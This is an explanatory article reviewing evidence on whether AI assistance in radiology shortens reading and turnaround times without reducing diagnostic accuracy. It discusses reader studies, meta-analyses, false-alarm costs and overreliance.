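# Does AI assistance make professionals faster without making them less accurate?

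## What do studies measure when they say AI saves time?

In AI-assisted decision-making, software gives a professional its assessment of a case and the professional makes the decision. For example, a radiologist at Changi General Hospital in Singapore opens a chest X-ray and sees a list of possible findings beside it, such as a nodule or fluid around a lung. Each finding comes with a probability and a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the suspicious area. The radiologist accepts or rejects the findings one by one, adds anything the software missed and signs the report.

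An AI prediction is the software's output on a single case. It may be a probability of disease, as here, a flag, or a recommended decision. Professionals are AI-assisted if they see the prediction before deciding, and unaided if they don't. Hospitals hope that assisted staff will get through more cases without making more mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from radiology, where workstations already log when a doctor opens an image and when the report is finished. There is much less evidence from public services, insurance and law.

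### Working time and waiting time

Time on task is the time a person actively spends on one case, from opening it to recording a decision. When the task is interpreting a medical image, this is called reading time. Turnaround time runs from when a case arrives, or a doctor orders it, until the report is final, so it includes the time the case waits in a queue.

A tool can shorten the wait before a scan is read without shortening the reading itself. Kiran Batra and colleagues in Dallas studied software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologists' list. Applied Radiology's *Worklist Prioritized by AI Reduces CT Report Turnaround and Wait Times* defines wait time as the time from the end of the scan to the start of the report, reading time as the time from then until the report is available, and turnaround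 as the sum of the two. For scans that showed a clot, Medical Xpress (2023) gives an average wait of 33.4 minutes before the software was introduced and 21.4 minutes after. Average reading time went from 26.5 minutes to 26.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' results were therefore available about 12 minutes sooner, but radiologists spent about as long reading each scan. These times don't show whether the reports became more or less accurate.

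Steven Rothenberg and colleagues in Alabama measured both time and accuracy for an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, patients waited less, but turnaround time, radiologists' accuracy and their rate of missed clots did not improve.

Studies also start and stop timing at different points. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024), a review of 48 imaging studies, defines turnaround as the time from the end of the scan to the final report. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) stops timing earlier, at the first preliminary report. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues at Changi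 started timing when the radiologist began a reporting session, and they warn that the result is not the time a patient waits.

In the study by Sridharan and colleagues, the size of the saving depends on which time is measured. With AI assistance, median reading time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, while mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82. Eight radiologists shared 1,054 X-rays, or about 132 each. Even at four minutes per X-ray, an equal share would take less than nine hours to read, so an average turnaround of more than fourteen hours probably includes a good deal of time not spent reading chest X-rays. The reading times may not be fully comparable either, because different computer systems logged the unaided and assisted sessions. The unaided medians are all whole minutes, which suggests that the system used for those sessions recorded time less precisely. The study did not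 assess diagnostic accuracy.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays, of which 20 show a tumour and 80 do not. The radiologist flags 16 of the 20 with tumours and clears 72 of the 80 without. Sensitivity, the share of actual positive cases that the reader catches, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity, the share of actual negative cases that the reader clears, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Overall, the radiologist is right on 88 of the 100 X-rays, but this figure is a poor guide on its own because someone who called every X-ray normal would be right on 80 and miss every tumour.

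Sensitivity and specificity also move in opposite directions when a reader becomes more or less willing to raise an alarm. If the same radiologist flags anything faintly suspicious, they might catch 19 tumours but clear only 60 healthy patients. Sensitivity has risen to 95% and specificity has dropped to 75%, though the radiologist is no better at telling who has a tumour.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a reader's skill separately from their willingness to raise an alarm. The reader scores each X-ray for suspicion. Pairing each of 20 tumour cases with each of 80 healthy ones gives 1,600 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the tumour case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If that happens in 1,440 pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.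 In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of detection software, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a measure based on this curve as part of the main analysis. It also wants sensitivity and specificity, calculated from the reader's actual decisions about whether to call patients back.

To show that a faster method is still accurate enough, researchers often test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin they set in advance.

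### The speed–accuracy trade-off

Studies need to measure both speed and accuracy because experimental psychologists have long found that, at a given level of difficulty, people who answer faster usually make more mistakes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of this tradeoff in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by how long they had taken and found that accuracy varied systematically with time.

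The leading explanation is that people collect noisy evidence bit by bit and answer once the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, they answer sooner but make more mistakes, because the noise has less time to average out. In the simplest version of this model, with two options, no initial leaning and the noise set to 1, the outcome depends only on the rate at which useful evidence comes in, *v*, and the threshold, *a*.

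- Share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))
- Average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

If *v* = 1 and *a* = 1, in arbitrary units, the person is right 88% of the time and needs 0.76 units of time. Halving the threshold *a* cuts the time to 0.23 units and accuracy to 73%. This trades accuracy for speed, which anyone can do without help by looking less carefully. Raising *v* to 1.5 while keeping the threshold at 1 improves both, giving 95% accuracy in 0.60 units. With this richer evidence, the person could also lower the threshold to two thirds and still be right 88% of the time, in 0.34 units.

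An AI prediction could make a radiologist faster in two ways. The information it carries may help the radiologist learn something useful about the image more quickly, or it may lead the radiologist to think a careful look is no longer necessary. Reading times alone cannot show which happened. Wolf and Lappe (2022), in *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, saw both patterns in a laboratory task in which 36 students had to look at a target and ignore a distractor. When money was at stake, students became faster and more accurate, and quicker uptake of information explained part of this in the model. When a correct glance instead gave them information they needed for a further task, they became faster and less accurate, which was explained in the model by a change in threshold.

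Advice may also tilt a decision before the person has looked at the evidence. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked pathologists and students to pick out leukaemia cells in images. On some trials, a red dot signalled that the next cell was probably cancerous. Participants knew the dot was right only 65% of the time, but it still shifted both groups' starting point slightly towards "cancerous". Such a shift saves time when the cue is right but makes an error more likely when it is wrong.

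In the same experiment, when people had one second per image instead of five, both groups lowered their thresholds. The students became measurably worse at telling the cells apart. The pathologists' scores also dropped, but with 19 pathologists, the drop could be due to chance. Trueblood and colleagues also cite a study of laboratory staff who screened slides using an automated system. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

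Ordinary hospital records do not always show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans with and without reporting errors. The 27 CT scans with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 minutes for those without, and the X-ray times were similarly close. The samples were small, and difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more errors, which would hide any increase in errors from rushing. A fair test would have the same people judge comparable cases at different speeds.

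### Three ways of using the prediction

In concurrent use, the professional sees the AI prediction while first judging the case. This could make the task faster or slower. A mark on the image may shorten the search, and a result with no marks may make it easier to stop looking, but the professional also has to read the prediction and check it if it seems doubtful.

In second-reader use, the professional makes a judgement before seeing the AI's prediction, so reviewing the prediction is an added step. A review by Wenderott and colleagues lists a study by Tchou and colleagues in which radiologists took 1 minute 58 seconds to read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and then another 23 seconds to go through the software's marks. The second look is meant to catch what the first one missed, so the extra time should be weighed against the extra findings, but the review concentrates on efficiency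 and gives only the time. The extra step can add little time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Fogliato and colleagues in which people spent about as long on a case whether they saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. One reason may be that experts who have already done the work pay less attention to the advice, even when it is right.

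Triage uses AI predictions to decide the order in which people read cases, or how many people read each one. Reordering should bring urgent cases forward and delay the others, without changing reading time. If ten scans take six minutes each, moving the ninth to the front gets it read 48 minutes sooner but delays each of the eight scans it overtakes by six minutes, so the average wait stays the same. Reordering alone therefore cannot explain the result at Changi, where turnaround fell by about 90% even for X-rays that the software had classed as normal. The same session had also introduced a tool that drafts the report, and the study's design makes it impossible to separate the two effects.

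When AI is used for triage, a wrong prediction shows up first as a delay. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a university hospital's X-ray queue to test whether triage would speed up the reporting of critical findings. They also sought a remedy for critical cases that the software wrongly clears, because those drop to the end of the list and can wait dangerously long. The average turnaround time for urgent cases should therefore be reported together with the longest waits.

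### Reader studies and real work

Most figures that pair speed with accuracy come from reader studies, in which several professionals judge the same stored cases with and without AI. The researchers already know the right answers from sources such as biopsies or follow-up, so they can score every decision. In the most complete design, every reader judges every case under both conditions, so differences between readers and between cases cancel out. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* is a small example with three readers. Their average time per chest X-ray fell from 13.4 seconds unaided to 10.6 with AI, and their sensitivity and AUC both rose. The software alone still performed better than the readers using it.

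When a study has people read the same case twice, anyone who remembers it will read it faster the second time and may recall the answer. Researchers therefore leave a gap, called the washout, between the two sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, and also recommends randomising readers, cases and conditions so that the AI-assisted reading does not always come second. Sridharan and colleagues kept the four-week gap but ran the AI-assisted session second for everyone, after a month in which the radiologists could get used to the new system. Some of the time they saved may come from having seen the X-rays before. Second-reader studies need no washout because the professional looks at the case, records an answer and then sees the prediction in the same sitting.

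Reader studies differ from clinical work in ways that a washout period cannot fix. The FDA points out that readers may behave differently because they know their answers will not affect any patient. Researchers also tend to include a higher proportion of diseased cases than readers would see at work, because a realistic sample might contain very few. Readers who notice this may become more suspicious than usual, and a time saving that depends on a long run of normal cases may shrink or disappear in the study.

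Other studies time people at their real work. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed eleven radiologists during their daily reading of 18,680 chest X-rays in late 2021, from opening the image to transcribing the report. The radiologists could see the AI results for two months but not for the other two. Nobody had to read an X-ray twice, and the department's usual mix of cases was used. However, the two periods contain different patients. A busy department also rarely has a confirmed diagnosis for every X-ray, so studies of this kind tend to provide strong evidence about time but weak evidence about accuracy.

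### Overreliance

Overreliance, which medical papers often call automation bias, means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues describe people who make mistakes by agreeing with a wrong prediction, including mistakes they might not have made alone. The simplest measure is how often a person ends up with the same wrong answer as the software in the cases the software got wrong. That count includes errors the person would have made anyway. To subtract those, researchers need an unaided answer to the same case. Second-reader studies collect one routinely, and concurrent studies get it from a separate session.

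Average accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example, who is right on 88 cases in 100, starts using software that is right on 90 and accepts every prediction at a glance. Reading time falls sharply and accuracy rises by two percentage points, but all ten of the software's errors go into the reports, including some the radiologist would have caught. Researchers can detect this overreliance only by measuring accuracy on the cases the software gets wrong. Because there are only ten of these in every hundred, they need a large set of cases or many readers to estimate that accuracy precisely.

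## How much time does AI save on average?

Published averages range from a time saving of about a quarter to no measurable saving. In a 2024 meta-analysis, which combined several studies into one estimate, Chen and colleagues found that AI shortened reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity. The same year, Wenderott and colleagues pooled comparable studies, using only those of real clinical work, and found no significant effect on time. Their estimate is so imprecise that a 27% saving falls within its range of uncertainty, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

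### The pooled estimates

Wenderott and colleagues found 33 studies that had timed people's work. The task took less time with AI in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of those. Eight studies found no reduction, and the other three tested AI as a second reader, which adds time by design. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* has a similar tally, with 22 of 31 studies reporting better efficiency, seven no change and two a loss. Both reviews cover routine imaging and may share some studies, so the second tally only weakly confirms the first. Neither tally shows how large the savings were.

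Wenderott and colleagues pooled 12 studies in three groups to estimate the size of AI's effect on time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer. In the table, a negative number means less time with AI.

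| Review | Time measured | Studies | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenderott and colleagues | Reading CT scans | 4 | −0.60 standard deviations | −2.02 to 0.82 |
| Wenderott and colleagues | Whole colonoscopy | 5 | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.76 to 0.67 |
| Wenderott and colleagues | Turnaround of scans flagged for brain bleeding | 3 | 0.03 standard deviations | −0.50 to 0.56 |
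| Singh and colleagues | Reading lung CT, second-reader use | 3 | 77.5 seconds | −57.5 to 212.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | Reading lung CT, concurrent use | 2 | −11.4 seconds | −498.7 to 476.0 |

A standard deviation measures how widely times spread around their mean. Reporting time savings in standard deviations lets researchers pool tasks of very different lengths, but it makes the savings hard to picture. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Chest CT Interpretation Times* (Yacoub et al., 2022), radiologists took an average of 7 minutes 1 second to read a chest CT unaided and 5 minutes 28 seconds with AI, with a standard deviation of roughly two and a half minutes. Converted to minutes using that standard deviation, the pooled estimate for CT reading is a saving of about 90 seconds per scan. The 95% interval, loosely the range of average effects that fit the data, runs from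 a saving of five minutes to a loss of two. The four pooled studies are therefore too imprecise to establish whether AI saves or loses time, and they don't show that it saves none.

The interval is so wide largely because the studies disagree. Wenderott and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation between results for CT reading reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Among the CT studies they list, Yacoub and colleagues found that reading time fell by 22% with AI, and Diao and colleagues found that it fell by 17%. Mueller and colleagues, with only two readers and 90 scans, found that it rose by 18% for the trainee and 4% for the senior doctor, though chance could explain both increases.

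The turnaround results are more puzzling because all three studies used the same company's software to flag suspected bleeding in the brain. Average turnaround fell from about 64 minutes to 53 in Davis and colleagues' American study, but rose from about 67 minutes to 80 in Zia and colleagues' Australian study. Both changes were statistically significant. One likely reason for the difference is that the hospitals used the software differently. Wenderott and colleagues class the American workflow as triage and the Australian one as second-reader use. An average of the two results would therefore be of little use to a hospital trying to predict what would happen if it bought the software.

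Results are similarly split for AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which software marks possible polyps while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Levy and colleagues found that the median procedure became two minutes shorter, while Quan and colleagues found that the mean became nearly two minutes longer. Software that finds more polyps may lengthen the procedure because the doctor then has to remove them.

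Only five of the 48 studies in the review reported changes in sensitivity or specificity, so we know little about how accuracy changed alongside these pooled times from clinical work. Singh and colleagues did pool sensitivity, and found that radiologists with AI caught about 14 percentage points more of the nodules. False alarms also rose in four of the five studies that counted them, by between 0.05 and 1.86 per scan. Singh and colleagues' time estimates are much weaker. Unaided readings in the pooled second-reader studies took roughly two to four minutes, so an interval of eight minutes in either direction for concurrent use is almost uninformative.

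### Lung screening and prostate scans

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of lung cancer screening. The three that compared reading times all found faster reading with AI. The studies differed too much to pool, so their results need to be interpreted separately.

Lo and colleagues found that 12 general radiologists took an average of 132 seconds per scan unaided and 98 seconds with AI, a saving of 26%. Their sensitivity for cancerous nodules rose by 15 percentage points and their specificity fell by 6. Jacobs and colleagues found a larger saving, with the median time falling from 160 seconds to 86. With AI, their readers also placed 66% of scans in the categories that require action, up from 53%, but the study had no confirmed diagnoses to check whether the additional scans belonged there.

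A British study compared two radiographers, who had AI but no experience of reporting chest CT, with experienced radiologists working unaided. The radiographers took a median of 3 and 5 minutes, compared with 10 for the radiologists. But the radiographers were reading stored scans, whereas the radiologists were doing their ordinary clinical work, so we cannot tell how much of the time difference was due to the software. The radiographers were also less accurate, with a sensitivity of 71% compared with 91%, and a specificity of 92% compared with 97%.

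Extra false alarms take up some of the time that faster reading frees. Geppert and colleagues estimated the effect of the changes in accuracy on a programme screening a million people, 0.5% of whom had lung cancer. With the figures from Lo and colleagues, radiologists would catch about 750 more cancers and send about 59,700 more people without cancer for follow-up. Saving 34 seconds on each of a million scans frees about 9,500 hours. If each of those 59,700 people had one extra scan, reading those scans at the faster pace would take about 1,600 hours, or a sixth of the saving. That leaves out the time of everyone else involved in the follow-up.

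*Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies, many of them using MRI. It reports that AI matched or improved radiologists' accuracy and cut reporting time by up to 56%. That is the largest reduction in the review, so it is a poor guide to the typical reduction. The studies were again too different to pool.

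### How researchers record the times

Of the 33 timed studies that Wenderott and colleagues found, 17 did not explain how they measured time. The others used surveys, stopwatches, observers or computer logs. The radiologists in the study by Yacoub and colleagues timed themselves with a stopwatch and knew when they had AI, so their expectations could have affected the result. Computer logs avoid self-timing, but they keep counting if a radiologist answers the phone or leaves a report open.

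Schmuelling and colleagues took reading times from a hospital information system. For CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lung, the mean was 85.5 minutes before the hospital introduced AI and 78.5 minutes after. The standard deviation before AI was 282 minutes, more than three times the mean. Reading times can't be negative, so a spread that wide means that a few scans had extremely long times, probably because something interrupted the work. Delays of several hours make a seven-minute difference hard to detect.

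Reading times are usually skewed, with many short readings and a few very long ones, which pulls the mean far above the median. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal, but a mean of 39 seconds. Nine examinations that took 16 seconds each and one that took 246 would give the same median and mean.

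Suppose AI then cuts each of the nine quick readings to 10 seconds, but lengthens the slow one to 320 seconds because the radiologist has to check a doubtful mark. The median falls from 16 seconds to 10, a saving of 38%. The mean rises from 39 seconds to 41, so the radiologist takes longer to finish the whole batch. Two studies of the same ten mammograms could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reported the median and the other the mean. The median describes a typical case, but a department working out how many radiologists it needs should use the mean, because staffing depends on total time.

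Wenderott and colleagues also judged most of the underlying studies to be at high risk of bias. Of the 45 studies that did not assign patients or cases at random, they rated 28 at serious risk, 12 at critical risk and only one at low risk. They rated all three randomised studies at high risk. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest. Hospitals that try a product and see no benefit may also be less likely to publish, so the tally of 22 studies out of 33 probably overstates how often the software helps.

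### Stored cases and real patients

Reader studies often report large time savings. In *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT*, for example, radiologists' average time fell from 83.8 seconds to 61.8, while the share of nodules they detected rose from 39.5% to 72.9%. The Korean study of chest X-rays found a smaller saving in daily practice, from 14.8 seconds to 13.3. However, AI predictions slightly slowed radiologists in an experiment with 227 participants.

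The mix of cases is one reason to expect a difference. Jacobs and colleagues chose their 160 scans so that 75% fell into the categories that call for action. At routine health check-ups in Seoul, radiologists working unaided found nodules in those categories in only about 10% of people. Software that finds and measures nodules helps much more when most scans contain one, so a time saving measured on Jacobs and colleagues' scans may be too high for the check-ups in Seoul.

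Pooling reader studies can also understate uncertainty, because readings by the same radiologist are not independent tests of the software. Suppose six radiologists each read 150 scans with and without AI, producing 900 readings under each condition. If one of them is a trainee who benefits unusually from AI, we would learn nothing from another 150 of that trainee's readings about how a seventh radiologist would respond. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that all seven studies in their review had this structure and that none published the data needed to correct for it. They treated the readings as independent and warn that the intervals in the table, although already wide, are probably too narrow as a result.

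### Recent measurements in clinics

AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* describes a randomised trial by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at check-ups in Seoul. The researchers assigned 911 people without symptoms to have their low-dose chest CT read with or without AI. Ten chest radiologists read the scans as part of their ordinary work between May and September 2025. The average reading took 172 seconds without AI and 187 seconds with it, a difference that chance could explain.

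This null result is more informative than the pooled one. If AI made no real difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 23% of the time (reported p = 0.23). If the researchers compared the means in the usual way, the data are consistent with anything from a saving of about 10 seconds to a slowdown of about 40 seconds. A 22% saving like the one Yacoub and colleagues found would have been 38 seconds, well outside that range.

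Both studies randomised scans in routine care, so that part of their design doesn't explain why their results differ. In Yacoub and colleagues' study, three readers at one American hospital took seven minutes to read a scan without AI, so they had more time to save than the readers in Hwang and colleagues' study in Seoul, who took under three. Hwang and colleagues suggest they got their result because the software did not fit smoothly into the hospital's existing image system, and because radiologists may check more carefully when the AI's output directly affects a patient's care.

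With AI, the Seoul radiologists found nodules that called for action in 16.9% of people, compared with 10.3% without it. Recommendations for a follow-up scan rose from 7.4% to 15.3%. After about seven months, no one in either group had been diagnosed with lung cancer, so it is too early to say whether the additional nodules mattered.

A larger study in *Radiology* in September 2026 found a saving. Jasika Paramasamy and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared chest CT reporting times in the year before the hospital introduced software for lung nodules with those in the year after. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, they analysed 39,323 scans from 19,433 patients, timing each from when a radiologist first opened the images to when one authorised the final report. The median time fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 minutes to 18.2, but rose by 7.1% for emergency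 patients.

The main weakness is that the hospital had no comparison group. If it also hired faster radiologists or changed its reporting system during those years, the before-and-after difference would include those effects too. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) reports the largest drop, from 28.5 minutes to 16.8, for scans timed to the patient's heartbeat. Doctors mostly order these scans to look at the heart and the large blood vessels around it, so it would be surprising if a lung nodule tool alone had saved nearly 12 minutes. Specialist chest radiologists became 25% faster, while general radiologists became only 2.6% faster. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the software and how well it fits into people's work may matter.

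The researchers estimate that the software could save about half of a full-time radiologist's work each year. That is roughly consistent with saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans, or about 1,000 hours. But this calculation assumes that the mean time per scan fell by as much as the median, and that radiologists were working during all the logged minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their logs only approximate active reading time. They did not assess diagnostic accuracy or the complexity of the scans.

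*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026), a study at two Beijing hospitals, did have a comparison group. It covers 185,044 CT reports by the same 74 radiologists before and after their hospitals introduced software for lung nodules. The researchers measured how the time to draft a chest report changed, then subtracted the change for other CT scans, such as head and abdomen scans, where the software wasn't used. This removes the effect of anything that sped up or slowed down all CT reporting equally. They excluded times under half a minute or over 40 minutes, about 5% of the total, because these were probably recording errors or interruptions.

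Across both hospitals, AI appeared to add 0.86 minutes per report, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.57. But drafting became 1.37 minutes faster relative to other scans at Beijing Anzhen Hospital, and 0.90 minutes slower at Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, where chance could explain the increase.

The combined figure may partly reflect a change in where the reports came from. Before AI, a chest report took about 9.2 minutes at Anzhen and 6.1 at Tsinghua Changgung. Anzhen adopted the software more than two years before Tsinghua Changgung, so its share of the chest reports rose from 21% before AI to 75% after. That shift alone would have raised the simple average by about 1.7 minutes. The researchers adjusted for general differences between the hospitals, but this may not have removed the effect of the shift, because chest reports took longer than other CT reports at Anzhen and less time at Tsinghua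 Changgung.

At Anzhen, the saving also grew with time. Drafting a chest report took 0.76 minutes less in the first year and about 2.6 minutes (28%) less by the second, while times for other scans barely changed. Tsinghua Changgung adopted the software too late to provide a second year of data, so it is unclear whether the saving would have grown there too. At both hospitals, the times cover only the junior radiologist's draft and not the senior radiologist's check afterward, so a faster draft would count as time saved even if it needed more correction.

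## Which cases and which readers become quicker?

A radiologist may finish sooner when the software finds nothing, but has to check anything it flags and describe any real finding in the report. The average time saved therefore depends on how often the software flags something and how long each flag takes to check.

### Clear and flagged X-rays

In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Hyun Joo Shin and colleagues measured the two effects separately at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. The eleven radiologists had 10 to 23 years' experience, and the hospital had been using the software for more than a year. The software scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 100 and marks any abnormality that scores at least 15. It still scored the X-rays in the two months when the researchers hid its results, so they could compare flagged X-rays read with and without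 the flags visible.

| Software's result | Average time, AI hidden | Average time, AI shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing flagged | 13.1 s | 10.8 s | 2.2 s faster |
| Something flagged | 18.4 s | 18.6 s | 0.2 s slower |
| All X-rays | 14.8 s | 13.3 s | 1.5 s faster |

With AI, radiologists spent about 17% less time on clear X-rays. Flagged ones took slightly longer, but chance could easily explain the increase. Radiologists saved 2.4 seconds on outpatients and 0.9 seconds on patients in general wards. Readings for intensive care patients took a second longer with AI, though this could also be due to chance. The differences are calculated before rounding.

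Hiding the scores for two months matters because flagged X-rays take longer to read even when readers can't see the scores. In German breast screening, the median reading time was 30 seconds for mammograms that the software left unclassified, nearly twice the time for those it tagged as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But the researchers had no reading times without the software, so the mammograms themselves may explain some or all of that gap.

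At Yongin, radiologists took longer to read X-rays with high scores, and the difference was larger when they could see the score. An X-ray that scored 90 took about 5 seconds longer to read than one that scored 10 when the score was hidden, and about 7 seconds longer when it was visible. For lung nodules, the same rise in score added about 8 seconds without AI and 13 with it. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists were taking time to judge whether the software was right and to describe the findings in more detail. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small experiment, fits that explanation. When a box marked the abnormality, readers found it sooner but looked at it for longer and took more time overall.

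Shin and colleagues did not check the diagnoses, so their data cannot show whether the extra time on high-scoring X-rays produced better reports or whether the quicker readings of clear ones missed things.

### How false alarms use up the saving

Let *f* be the share of cases that the software flags, *c* the time saved on a clear case and *k* the time added to a flagged one. Then

- Average saving = (1 − *f*) × *c* − *f* × *k*

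At Yongin the software flagged 41% of X-rays, so the average saving should be 0.59 × 2.2 − 0.41 × 0.2, or about 1.2 seconds. The measured saving was 1.5 seconds, probably in part because the radiologists had easier X-rays in the months with AI, when the software flagged 37% of them, compared with 45% in the other months. The worklist showed each score before the radiologist opened the image, and the researchers suspect that some participants chose low-scoring X-rays. If so, colleagues outside the study would have read more of the difficult ones, and the department as a whole would have saved less than the eleven participants did.

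The true value of *k* may also be higher than 0.2 seconds. The researchers excluded readings longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, because interruptions could have caused them, but some may have been long checks of doubtful flags.

The average saving falls to zero when the flagged share reaches *c* / (*c* + *k*). With the Yongin figures, that share is 92%. If flags take longer to check, the saving disappears at a much lower share. The next table assumes radiologists still save 2.2 seconds on every clear X-ray.

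| Share flagged | Each flag adds 0.2 s | Each flag adds 5 s | Each flag adds 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 s saved | 1.5 s saved | 1.0 s saved |
| 20% | 1.7 s saved | 0.8 s saved | 0.2 s lost |
| 41% | 1.2 s saved | 0.8 s lost | 2.8 s lost |

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's Center for AI in Medicine and Imaging, thinks such losses are a real problem. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he says detection tools can slow radiologists down by making them track down every detection and work out which are false.

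Something like this seems to have happened at an American teleradiology service, where radiologists read scans sent from distant hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) describes software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 92%. But only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, so even with a low false-alarm rate, about four in five flags were wrong.

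Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a falsely flagged scan. That was 75 seconds longer than they had spent on scans without a bleed before the service introduced the software. To make up for the 4,464 false flags, they would have had to save about 6 seconds on each of the 52,281 correctly cleared scans. Instead, cleared scans took 13 seconds longer than before.

A false flag probably adds less than 75 seconds, because the scans that confuse software may be slow to read anyway. At Yongin, flagged X-rays took 5 seconds longer than clear ones even when the radiologists could not see the flags. Other changes at the service between the two periods could also have affected the times. The researchers scored the software against the radiologists' own reports, so they could not tell whether the radiologists became more or less accurate.

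A later survey of 65 radiologists who had used the tool helps explain why clear results saved no time. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026), only four said they tended to look less carefully at a scan after the software had cleared it. Seven said the tool had reduced their reading time, and 22 said the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. More than four may have relaxed their attention without noticing. But if most of them read cleared scans as carefully as before, they could save little time on those scans, though they could still catch the roughly one in four bleeds that the software missed.

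False flags do not always slow readers this much. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a large trial of chest X-ray software, the staff who wrote the reports said they could dismiss most false findings quickly. This is closer to the Yongin result. A radiologist can probably dismiss a mark on a single X-ray at a glance, whereas a suspected bleed on a CT scan may require scrolling back through many images.

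*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found the reverse of the Yongin pattern with an earlier version of the same company's software. At three Korean health-screening centres, the median reading time rose from 14 seconds to 19 after the software was introduced. Normal X-rays took longer to read and abnormal ones took less time. The paper reports both changes as 0.2 seconds, but if its model were in seconds, a normal X-ray would take under four seconds to read. The figures are probably logarithms, which would mean that normal X-rays took about 22% longer and abnormal ones about 15% less time.

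The two studies define "normal" differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Shin and colleagues used the software's result, while Kim and colleagues used the radiologist's report. The software had flagged 343 of the 2,770 X-rays that radiologists at the screening centres reported as normal. Kim and colleagues counted the time spent dismissing those false alarms as time on normal X-rays, whereas Shin and colleagues' definition would count it as time on flagged X-rays. Radiologists at the screening centres also had to open a second image to see the software's result, and could not see a score beforehand on the worklist. Kim and colleagues had only three radiologists, one at each centre, and compared different patients nine months apart, so their result is weaker evidence about the software's effect. They measured how often the radiologists agreed with the software, but not whether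 either was right.

### What the radiologist has to report

The same software can save a lot of time or almost none, depending on the task. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read liver CT scans from 277 patients with bowel cancer, which often spreads to the liver. In one task, they reported every lesion they could see, including harmless cysts. In the other, they reported only lesions that might be metastases, tumours that have spread from the original cancer. They did each task once with AI and once without.

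When the radiologists had to report everything, their median time per scan fell from 38 seconds to 30 with AI. Their sensitivity for metastases stayed at 68%. Their specificity was 83% without AI and 84% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had to report only suspicious lesions, their time per scan barely fell, from 18 seconds to 17, but their sensitivity rose from 62.5% to 66.8%, while specificity stayed at about 90%.

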